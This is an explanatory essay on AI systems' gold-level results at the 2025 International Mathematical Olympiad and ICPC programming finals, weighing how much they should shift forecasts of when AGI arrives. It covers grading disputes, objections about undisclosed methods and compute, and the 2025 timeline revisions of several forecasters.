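# The 2025 IMO and ICPC results as evidence against lengthening AGI timelines

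## What did AI systems achieve at the 2025 mathematics and programming contests?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for pre-university students. In September, both companies reported gold-level results at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams write programs that solve algorithmic problems. Over the same months, many forecasters were predicting later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) put the usual shift at a couple of years. Other people cited the contest results as a reason not to lengthen timelines.

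A person's AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives, and lengthening it means moving probability from earlier years to later ones. How much a piece of news should change the timeline depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the news is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose someone gives AGI within ten years a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. News that is twice as probable if AGI arrives in that time than if it doesn't doubles the odds to one to two, which raises the chance to 33%. Even impressive news should not change the estimate if it is equally probable in both cases.

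The systems in the contests were reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when someone gives it a problem, through longer thinking or many parallel attempts. Developers can often raise a model's score by using more of it. The argument over timelines also relies on the time horizon, a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

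### The Mathematical Olympiad

Each country sends up to six students to the IMO. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, writing out full proofs with pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Each day typically has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, so few contestants usually solve Problems 3 and 6.

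Marking a proof takes judgement, and the IMO uses a procedure called coordination to do it. The organisers fix a marking scheme before the exam. Afterwards, coordinators from the host country and the leaders of the national teams read the scripts separately, then meet to settle the scores, according to vEnhance (2025). vEnhance is the pen name of Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025.

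The IMO's official *Results* lists 630 contestants from 110 countries in 2025, of whom 72, about 11%, won gold medals. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) instead reports 641 students from 112 countries. Gold required 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions, and no gold threshold since 1995 had been higher. Five students scored the full 42.

OpenAI announced its result first. On 19 July, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei reported on social media that an experimental, unreleased model had solved Problems 1 to 5, for 35 points. The model read the official problem statements and worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as Scientific American also reported. It had no tools or internet access, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI hired former IMO medallists from outside the company to grade the proofs. Three of them marked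 each proof and had to agree on the score.

Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three-person core team, gives more detail. Noam Brown said the team had scaled up parallel computation as well as thinking time, with a "multi-agent component", but would not discuss the exact techniques. On Problem 6, the team used a lot of compute and got back "No answer", which Brown's colleague Sheryl Hsu found disappointing but preferable to an invented proof. Wei called the model's writing style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs to make them easier to follow, but published the originals.

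Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with the same score on the same five problems. Its system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company gave this version extra reinforcement learning that drew on theorem-proving and multi-step reasoning data, supplied a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to the instructions. IMO coordinators graded the proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the score of 35 points.

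In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-level score one point short of the gold threshold. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the systems then ran for two to three days. The 2025 system worked from the official text and finished within the contest's time limit, which is arguably a bigger change than the seven extra points.

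The timing of the announcements also caused a dispute. The IMO had asked the companies cooperating with it to hold their results until 28 July, though Google later got permission to publish sooner. OpenAI, which was not one of those companies, said that an IMO board member had asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony.

Both scores were exactly at the gold threshold, so losing one point would have turned gold into silver, and the gold result therefore depends on the quality of the grading. Some people close to the official marking were unhappy with how the AI scripts were graded. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot, without the confidential marking schemes and cross-checking used for students' scripts. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by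 a different author, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

Still, the scores look sound. Both companies published their proofs, and a commenter with competition experience who read the proofs for three of the problems expected full marks on each, despite their verbosity. Nobody outside the companies checked how the systems arrived at the proofs. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO did not validate their system or processes as part of its review. According to AFP, Dolinar cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had intervened.

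### The programming finals

Grading is much less of an issue in programming, because a judge can run each submitted program against hidden tests. At the ICPC finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. Only fully correct solutions count. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by total time, including a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem they later solve. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), St. Petersburg State University won with eleven problems solved. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved ten, and Tsinghua University took the last of the four gold medals with nine. None of the 139 teams solved Problem C, and they made only four attempts at it in total.

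An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including Problem C. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the system competed live in a remote environment under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its combined time of 677 minutes would have placed it second, ahead of Tokyo, which took 1,116 minutes for the same number of problems.

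Problem C is a fair example of the difficulty. Contestants had to find the setting of a network of ducts that fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct may be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, a weight for how much to favour it over the others. For any fixed set of weights, dynamic programming (building the answer up from answers to smaller pieces) finds the best setting. By the minimax theorem, the best rate attainable for the slowest reservoir equals the lowest value that the best weighted flow can take as the weights vary. Gemini therefore had to search for the weights that produce this lowest value. Because the value forms a bowl shape as the weights vary, Gemini could close in on the minimum with nested ternary searches, which discard a third of the remaining range at each step.

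OpenAI's system solved all twelve ICPC problems, which no human team did. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system combined GPT-5, which was already publicly available, with an experimental reasoning model, and that neither had been trained specifically for the ICPC. Both models generated candidate solutions, and the experimental model selected which to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, all accepted on the first attempt. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. The eight rejections would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's time, but the team would still have placed first, because solving twelve problems beats solving eleven regardless of time.

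OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky later confirmed to Willison that the models could compile and run their programs but had no internet access. The students can run their code too. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* adds that an official ICPC judge evaluated the submissions in parallel with the human entries. It is unclear how closely the rest of the set-up matched the students'. In a thread by jonathanirvings on the programming site Codeforces, one commenter quoted the ICPC's statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and suspected that Google's entry had run under tighter conditions.

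Between the two contests, OpenAI also reported a gold-level score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming contest for school students. Hsu said its system came sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

### Whether the conditions matter

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, made the best-known objection to reading much into such scores. He argued that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it gets and on how its makers report the results.

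Tao asked readers to imagine human teams sitting the same IMO problems under altered rules. The team leader might give the students several days for each question, or put them in a machine where months pass during the four and a half hours of the exam. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks, algebra software and internet searches. The six students might work together and tell one another about dead ends, while the leader nudges them towards promising approaches. Or all six might write solutions, with the leader submitting only the best and quietly withdrawing the team if none is good. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that could not always win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method the developers had not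 disclosed in advance, and added that the point was not specific to any one company.

According to the companies, their models had no internet access and kept to the time limit in July 2025, so some of these changes did not apply. Others applied at least in part. Parallel thinking looks much like six students pooling their work, or like the time machine, and Gemini was given hints and a corpus of solutions. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* similarly criticizes the "best-of-n" strategy, in which a model generates several solutions and submits the one it grades highest, and suggests that human scores would probably rise too under such a rule. Neither company gave the number or cost of its parallel attempts in its account of its IMO result.

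Such help can make a real difference. Commenters on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* pointed to outside researchers who had got the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems. Their prompts included suggestions such as using induction on Problem 1, a hint any contestant would have welcomed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted Tao's objections as valid but thought they changed little. He argued that if the models really had no outside tools or internet access, the missing details mainly affect comparisons between models, within a fairly narrow range of ability. It seemed fair to him to let an AI run many copies of itself in the test, since it can also do so on real work. Mowshowitz added that 99.99% of high-school students would almost always still score zero if given every advantage in Tao's thought experiment except proof assistants,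 internet searches and hints that are enough to earn the first point.

Mowshowitz seems right about the broad conclusion. Anyone can read the proofs and see that a machine can now write correct proofs for five new olympiad problems, although judging whether the models are better contestants than the gold medallists requires the information that Tao asked for. The gaps matter more to forecasters, because it is hard to estimate how soon such reasoning will be cheap enough for everyday use without knowing what the scores cost to achieve. Tao's last example, the team that quietly withdraws, also affects the likelihood ratio. If laboratories announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, a run of announced successes is fairly probable whether AGI is near or far.

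## How much progress in reasoning did the results show?

Two AI researchers estimated the chance of an AI winning IMO gold years before it happened, so we can tell how surprised they should have been. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance and wanted a concrete prediction on which they differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI a less than 8% chance of winning gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky's estimate was over 16%.

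### What the surprise was worth

If Christiano's probability of an AI winning gold was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's was exactly 16%, the result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view, a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because that outcome would have been 92% likely on his view and 84% likely on Yudkowsky's, a ratio of about 1.1.

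Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% "or something like that". (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the implied likelihood ratio is again 2. The match is a coincidence, since the first ratio compares two forecasters and the second compares worlds with and without transformative AI by 2040.

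Christiano gave AI a less than 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, usually Problem 6. However, he also said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and didn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. If the smaller update means a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for example, his 25% becomes 33% instead of 40%.

Christiano was cautious because winning gold depends partly on which problems are set. With four Olympiads to try, an AI would fairly probably meet one that suited it. A commenter who had won an IMO silver medal gave the 2015 paper as an example, saying a dedicated system might score 35 points on it without making progress on Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. In 2025, general language models scored 35 points and missed Problem 6, which was also combinatorics. Christiano also admitted that he and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question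 for only a few hours, and that he had never worked on theorem proving.

Crowd forecasts also moved much earlier. According to a tally that circulated after OpenAI's announcement, the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 by July 2024. Most of that shift came in the first year, and the actual result beat the 2024 forecast by only about a year, so it was a much smaller surprise to people who had kept up than to anyone who had last thought about the question in 2021. Even so, traders on prediction markets still thought a 2025 gold unlikely shortly before the contest, and the price on Manifold jumped to 93% after the news.

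### Longer problems and general methods

Alexander Wei of OpenAI measured the progress by how long top human solvers need per problem. They need about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, about 1 minute for the MATH benchmark of competition questions, about 10 for the AIME (an American invitational exam), and about 100 for the IMO. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu said OpenAI's models had gone from 12% on the AIME to IMO gold in around 15 months. In that time, problem length increased tenfold, which is a doubling roughly every four and a half months, and this rate doesn't account for the large rise in success rate.

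The ladder is only a rough guide, because its figures are round estimates and the time a person needs only loosely indicates how hard a problem is for a model. The top rung also covers a wide range of difficulty, since contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem whether it is routine or nearly impossible.

OpenAI's researchers seemed most excited about the method. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and Noam Brown said new techniques had made language models much better at hard-to-verify tasks. "This wasn't a system built for math," OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. On the AIME, a program can do this by comparing an integer with the answer key, but a proof runs to pages and can take an expert hours to grade.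 If training can succeed without a quick automatic check, it might also work for much professional and scientific work.

### Five easier problems and a brutal one

Greg Burnham argued the opposite in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). He relied on Evan Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025), which runs in steps of five up to an effective maximum of 50. Chen puts 25 at the centre and calls it the lowest rating at which team members from top countries could conceivably have difficulty. The ratings below are Chen's, and the descriptions follow Burnham's.

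| Problem | MOHS rating | Subject | What the two companies' models produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | A proof with a lot of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A proof by long calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | A proof by the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | A proof by the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | A proof by the usual human route |
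| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | No correct answer |

The 2025 IMO had an unusual mix of difficulty ratings. Five of its six problems were rated 25 or below, and the other was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

Before the contest, AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national olympiad. MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, ran publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3 in the best of four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

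The 2025 IMO had no problems rated 30 to 45 for difficulty, which could have separated a model slightly better than its predecessors from a much better one. Either might have solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed Problem 6. Harmonic's system solved the same five problems by a very different method, writing formal proofs that a computer can check. This suggests that the score depended heavily on the choice of problems.

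Problem 3 was the hardest one that the models solved. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for every a and b. Contestants must find the smallest constant c for which f(n) never exceeds c times n. Because the condition holds for every pair of numbers, the obvious move is to plug in convenient ones, and Chen's solution goes roughly like this:

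1. Set both a and b to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ, so any prime that divides f(n) also divides n.
2. Plug in primes. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. The first case needs only c = 1, so the second decides the answer.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1. But r also divides rⁿ, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. Hence f(n) is a power of 2.
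4. Set b = 3. Now f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides this number is at most four times the largest power of 2 that divides n. So f(n) is at most 4n.
5. A function with f(4) = 16 satisfies the condition, so no constant below 4 will do.

Both companies' proofs follow this path with small variations. The steps take skill, but someone who keeps substituting sensible values will probably find them.

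Problem 1 was easier for people but harder for models. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to either axis or to the line x + y = 0 (IMO, 2025). Contestants must cover a triangle of grid points with n lines and determine how many can be sunny. The trick is that with four or more lines, one must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating the step reduces the problem to n = 3. Chen makes the reduction in one sentence. The models wrote paragraphs of algebra to reach it, and no publicly available model in MathArena's test solved the problem. Burnham thinks language models lack spatial intuition and that the experimental models had enough thinking time to work around this.

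In Problem 6, contestants had to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and column keeps exactly one bare square. The naive guess is 4,048 tiles, and the right answer is 2,112. Burnham inferred from the scores that no language model had found the right answer, let alone proved that it was the minimum. He would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem that required the same creativity and abstraction.

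All this depends on one coach's ratings. Chen meant the scale to help students and coaches find suitable practice problems, and he had disowned it by January 2024 in a post titled *MOHS was a mistake*. But official scores support his rating of Problem 3, which was the easiest Problem 3 or 6 since 2000 by average human score.

The analysis is harder to reconcile with Burnham's own forecasts. In his preview for Epoch AI, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, and wrote that solving either problem would at a minimum be a leap in proof-writing. A model then solved Problem 3. He was presumably expecting a typical Problem 3, so it is fair to give the result somewhat less weight. Even so, he said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that language models had gotten better at proofs sooner than he expected.

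Burnham also conceded that the models had become more reliable. Each company had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Suppose a system can solve all five problems but has only a 70% chance of getting each one right in a single submission. It will get all five right about 17% of the time, compared with about 77% if its chance per problem is 95%, so a perfect result is evidence of reliability.

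### Whether the methods were general

The claim about general methods would matter most for timelines if true, but in July 2025 the public had no direct evidence for it beyond OpenAI's own statements. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the new model had scored only slightly better than Google DeepMind's 2024 system. The excitement therefore depended on the new model being far more general. Brown also said that the preceding months of work had included collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. That is compatible with a general method, but it makes the result a weaker test of one.

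Some readers doubted that olympiad proofs are hard to verify. Burnham took a middle position, arguing that software cannot automatically check a proof in ordinary language, but people have well-developed standards for judging one. Two olympiad graders will usually agree on a proof. Much other work has no such standards, and two experts may never agree on whether a business strategy was sound.

It is also possible that the gold needed no new training technique. As Epoch AI noted, the outside researchers who got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the first five problems reportedly used only a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and has it check and revise its drafts. However, their induction hint for Problem 1 covers the step that models find hard, which makes the result weaker evidence. MathArena also used a scaffold, in which the model wrote 32 solutions for each of its four attempts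 and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. This apparently raised scores a good deal.

If ordinary models can come close to gold with more computation, OpenAI's new techniques look less necessary. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model, so this evidence also supports the broader claim that olympiad proofs no longer require a specialised system. Later releases support that claim too. On a difficulty scale that Epoch AI built from Chen's ratings and another set, public models solved over 95% of problems rated up to 5. GPT-5, which went on general release weeks after the contest, solved over 67% of those rated 6 to 7, and Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to reliability.

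### Whether gold was on trend

Some people argued that a gold should have surprised nobody, because it was predictable from METR's time horizons. One such calculation started from OpenAI's o3, which could complete software tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% reliability. o3 had come out three months earlier, and adding a six-month lag between building a model and releasing it gives nine months of progress. If the horizon doubles every three months, it grows from 20 minutes to 160 in that time, well over the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem.

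One weakness of this calculation is that the author made it after the event, using several adjustable assumptions. The three-month doubling time assumes faster progress in mathematics than in software. The six-month delay is a guess, and OpenAI had shown a version of o3 in December 2024, well before its release. A critic used an equally simple calculation to reach the opposite conclusion. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May, and the critic reasoned that reaching 80% should take two more doublings, but there had been time for only two-thirds of one.

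Still, the rough agreement with the trend is some evidence. Gold in 2025 was close to what people had predicted if they already expected the trend to continue and to hold in mathematics, so it gave them little reason to change their timelines. It was more informative for anyone who had expected progress to stall on long proofs.

### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, Huawei and the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu each announced that its AI system had solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, and had a time limit for submitting solutions. Xiaohongshu said that the rules barred human intervention and that it had sent its solutions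 to the organisers for grading. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) describes the company's model, dots-note-3.0, as the lightest in its family. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, tried the problems on four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, describes Anthropic's method in more detail. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem without tools, and a panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than one correct solution to each problem. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 90% chance of success on each would get all 24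 right only about 8% of the time. The result also suggests that models can do much of the grading, although a set of correct proofs cannot test whether the panel would have caught a wrong one.

The cost has also fallen. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points for 12 cents. This was a single run, only one point above the gold threshold, but the models that reached gold in 2025 were unreleased and used an undisclosed amount of computation.

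The 2026 paper was also a better test of hard problems. The models solved both Problem 3 and Problem 6, while most members of good national teams failed at least one of them. The British team scored 8 of 42 points on Problem 3 and 11 on Problem 6, based on the individual marks in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The Australians scored 4 and 7, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), and the Americans, who came second overall, scored 27 and 30.

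Neither problem was necessarily as hard as Problem 6 in 2025. Four of the six Americans solved the 2026 Problem 6, so it was probably some way short of brutal. A perfect score also doesn't settle Burnham's question about creativity, because AlphaProof solved its 40-rated problem in 2024 by repeatedly applying the given condition in a long case-by-case argument. But the gap he identified in the 2025 evidence, between medium problems and a brutal one, largely closed within a year.

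## Did the results weigh against longer AGI timelines in 2025?

Within weeks of the IMO golds, some well-known forecasters moved their dates later. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts when AI will fully automate AI research and development, to the point where firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. At the start of 2025, he gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut these figures to about 15% and 45%. His probability for the four years between those dates therefore rose from 25% to about 30%, which accounts for half of the ten points he took from the years before 2029.

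Greenblatt made the cut even though AI was improving faster than before by METR's measure. He put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had thought an even faster year quite plausible, with models completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about eight months behind that at the 2025 rate. Greenblatt also suspected that much of the speed-up came from a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

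His lower figure for 2029 came from adding up several delays. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days from then on. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, so reaching month-long tasks would take eight to nine doublings, or about four years at that rate. Reaching them by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected perhaps two more years before AI could do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months before it could do the rest of AI research.

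Daniel Kokotajlo moved further. He leads the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. By AGI, he means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median date for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February, the end of 2029 in August, and December 2030 by January 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland's median went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November.

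These revisions are not independent, since Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's analysis when he gave his August figure. His first revision, from 2027 to 2028, came months before the Olympiad. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's 2027 date with the group's later medians, although Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

The crowd moved in the same direction. Over the year to January 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their date for the public announcement of the first "general AI system" from July 2031 to November 2033. Some people held firm, however. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the end of August that things were "pretty well on track" for what the company calls powerful AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to be buildable by the end of 2026. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6%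 chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### The case for lengthening

Wiblin later collected the reasons for the change, and the contest results bear on some of them much more than others.

One reason timelines lengthened was that reasoning models generalised less well than people had hoped. Companies had trained them on work that a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. Many people hoped the skill would spread to messier tasks, because training models to follow instructions had earlier made them better at almost everything users asked of them. But models that had become far better at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timelines, because such generalisation had been one plausible route to very rapid progress.

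The IMO golds count somewhat against this reason, because written proofs are hard to verify. But writing a proof is still much less messy than organising an event.

Another reason was that many of the gains came from using more test-time compute. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to it. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips in the world to give models ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. More reinforcement learning also looked likely to require a lot of compute, because a model might reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a researcher whose analyses Wiblin relied on, estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as compute-efficient as training a model to predict the next word.

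The golds help much less here, and may even fit the pessimistic account. In *thebayesian's shortform*, the forecaster thebayesian (2025) thought it somewhat plausible that OpenAI's IMO model was only marginally better than o3 but made better use of a huge amount of test-time compute, perhaps through hundreds of attempts. If so, few customers could afford to repeat the result.

Other reasons for longer timelines had nothing to do with how well models reason. AI systems didn't learn on the job as new employees do, and AI companies do much besides writing software. Some of the lengthening came from correcting a mistake in the *AI 2027* team's first model, which had left out the fact that research improvements tend to get harder to find. Including it added one to two years.

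Wiblin himself wasn't very confident in the pessimistic case. Companies had run into diminishing returns on one method after another, and each time they had found something else to scale up.

### Was GPT-5 a fair guide?

Much of the public argument was about GPT-5, which disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

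But OpenAI had publicly warned against reading GPT-5 this way. In the July announcement that Willison reproduced, the company called its IMO model an experimental research model and distinguished it from GPT-5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the IMO model used new techniques intended for future models, and that the company would not release anything with that level of ability "for many months". A reader of Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models.

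A commentator who posts as Prinz made the same point with some sarcasm. He said AGI was "proven wrong" because OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model. OpenAI could have used the name for o3 four months earlier, or for the gold-winning model four months later. Either choice would have changed the headlines but not the technology.

This argument works well against Krishnan but is weaker against Greenblatt, who relied on a trend in publicly released models. If companies always hold their best model back for about six months, the trend already includes that delay. Learning about one unreleased model should then change the forecast only if the delay has grown or the model is better than the trend predicted. Still, one of Greenblatt's readers asked whether he was reading too much into a single release. OpenAI might have been trying to match its competitors with the smallest model possible,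 and to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, when it could have released something stronger.

Zvi Mowshowitz took up the argument in September, writing that OpenAI had botched the launch of GPT-5 but that the model was on trend. He thought that even one disappointing model from one company couldn't have shown that AGI was far away. He found Krishnan's view reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. He considered AGI in 2026 effectively impossible, wouldn't rule out 2027, and gave 2031 as a loosely held median for a typical definition of AGI.

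The sceptics' dates were closer to the Metaculus forecast than their rhetoric suggested. Gary Marcus had just argued in *The New York Times* that GPT-5 showed progress from scaling had slowed. When someone asked him about dates, he said he might agree to a range of 8 to 15 years. The early end of that range is 2033, the same year as the Metaculus forecasters' revised estimate.

The ICPC result made GPT-5 an even stranger choice as proof of a stall, since GPT-5 itself solved eleven of the twelve problems. Greenblatt posted before the finals, so he could not have considered this result, but it probably shouldn't have changed his forecast much. His forecast depended on month-long projects, and an ICPC problem is a small, exactly specified task that a team finishes in an afternoon.

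Some of the progress he had hoped for arrived later in the year. He had thought that by August models might score 75–80% on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks. According to Epoch AI, the best score had reached 82% by the end of December.

### Would olympiad methods help with software?

In the comments on Greenblatt's post, one reader wrote that a gold without formal proof languages had been unexpected. Since the method wasn't in GPT-5, the reader thought it was worth waiting to see what came of it, as it might not matter in 2025 but could in 2026.

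Greenblatt asked why the IMO gold should matter for agentic software engineering, where a model works through a programming project by itself. He guessed that the progress in math would transfer fairly weakly to software unless the gold came from general-purpose advances. OpenAI's researchers had credited the result to progress on hard-to-verify tasks, but he didn't think verification was the main obstacle in software, where a model can usually check its code by running it.

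Another reader was surprised by this. They argued that AI companies can already improve their models quickly on tasks that are easy to check, so tasks with poor feedback are the likely bottleneck for an intelligence explosion (a loop in which AI rapidly builds better AI). They also thought poor feedback might explain why models do better on benchmarks than in daily work. If so, progress on those tasks would be hugely important, for software as well.

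Greenblatt agreed that this was probably right and mostly retracted his comment. He said he had been thinking of a route to short timelines in which models improve quickly at easily checked work and become very good at software without improving much at anything else. If progress on that route was slower than he had expected, weak performance on hard-to-verify tasks might not be what was holding AI back. He still expected no noticeable jump when the IMO methods reached commercial models.

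The first reader also suggested a mechanism involving "context rot", the tendency of coding agents to get worse as the text they are working with grows. A model that can work on an olympiad problem for an hour and a half presumably suffers less from this. Greenblatt doubted it, because he thought the model had probably written no more than about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in any one line of reasoning and had combined many such lines.

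Neither of them could settle the question without knowing how the system worked. But the retraction removed the strongest reason for ignoring the gold-medal result, that it came from the wrong kind of task. The remaining reason was a general expectation that new methods improve products gradually.

One commenter compared models' performance and argued that skill in mathematics was only weakly correlated with skill in agentic coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of o3 on olympiad problems but did worse on METR's tasks and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes. Anthropic's Claude models were relatively poor at mathematics but about as good as any at agentic coding. The commenter added that competition programming seemed to correlate more closely with mathematics.

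That is a fair description of mid-2025, but it covers only three companies, each with its own training priorities. Across a wider range of models, Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, were quite strongly correlated with scores on coding and machine-learning benchmarks. These observations can both be true, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, while the current model that is best at mathematics need not be the best at programming. The improvement over time matters more for timelines, but it doesn't prove that gains in one skill transfer to others, because companies work on many skills at once.

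### How far to move

People who cited the golds against longer timelines could have meant that forecasters should lengthen their timelines by less, not lengthen them at all, or shorten them. For example, a forecaster might start the year with Greenblatt's 25% for automated AI research by 2029 and drop to 15% on the coding evidence alone, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 against early automation. The table shows where the forecaster should end up after also counting the golds.

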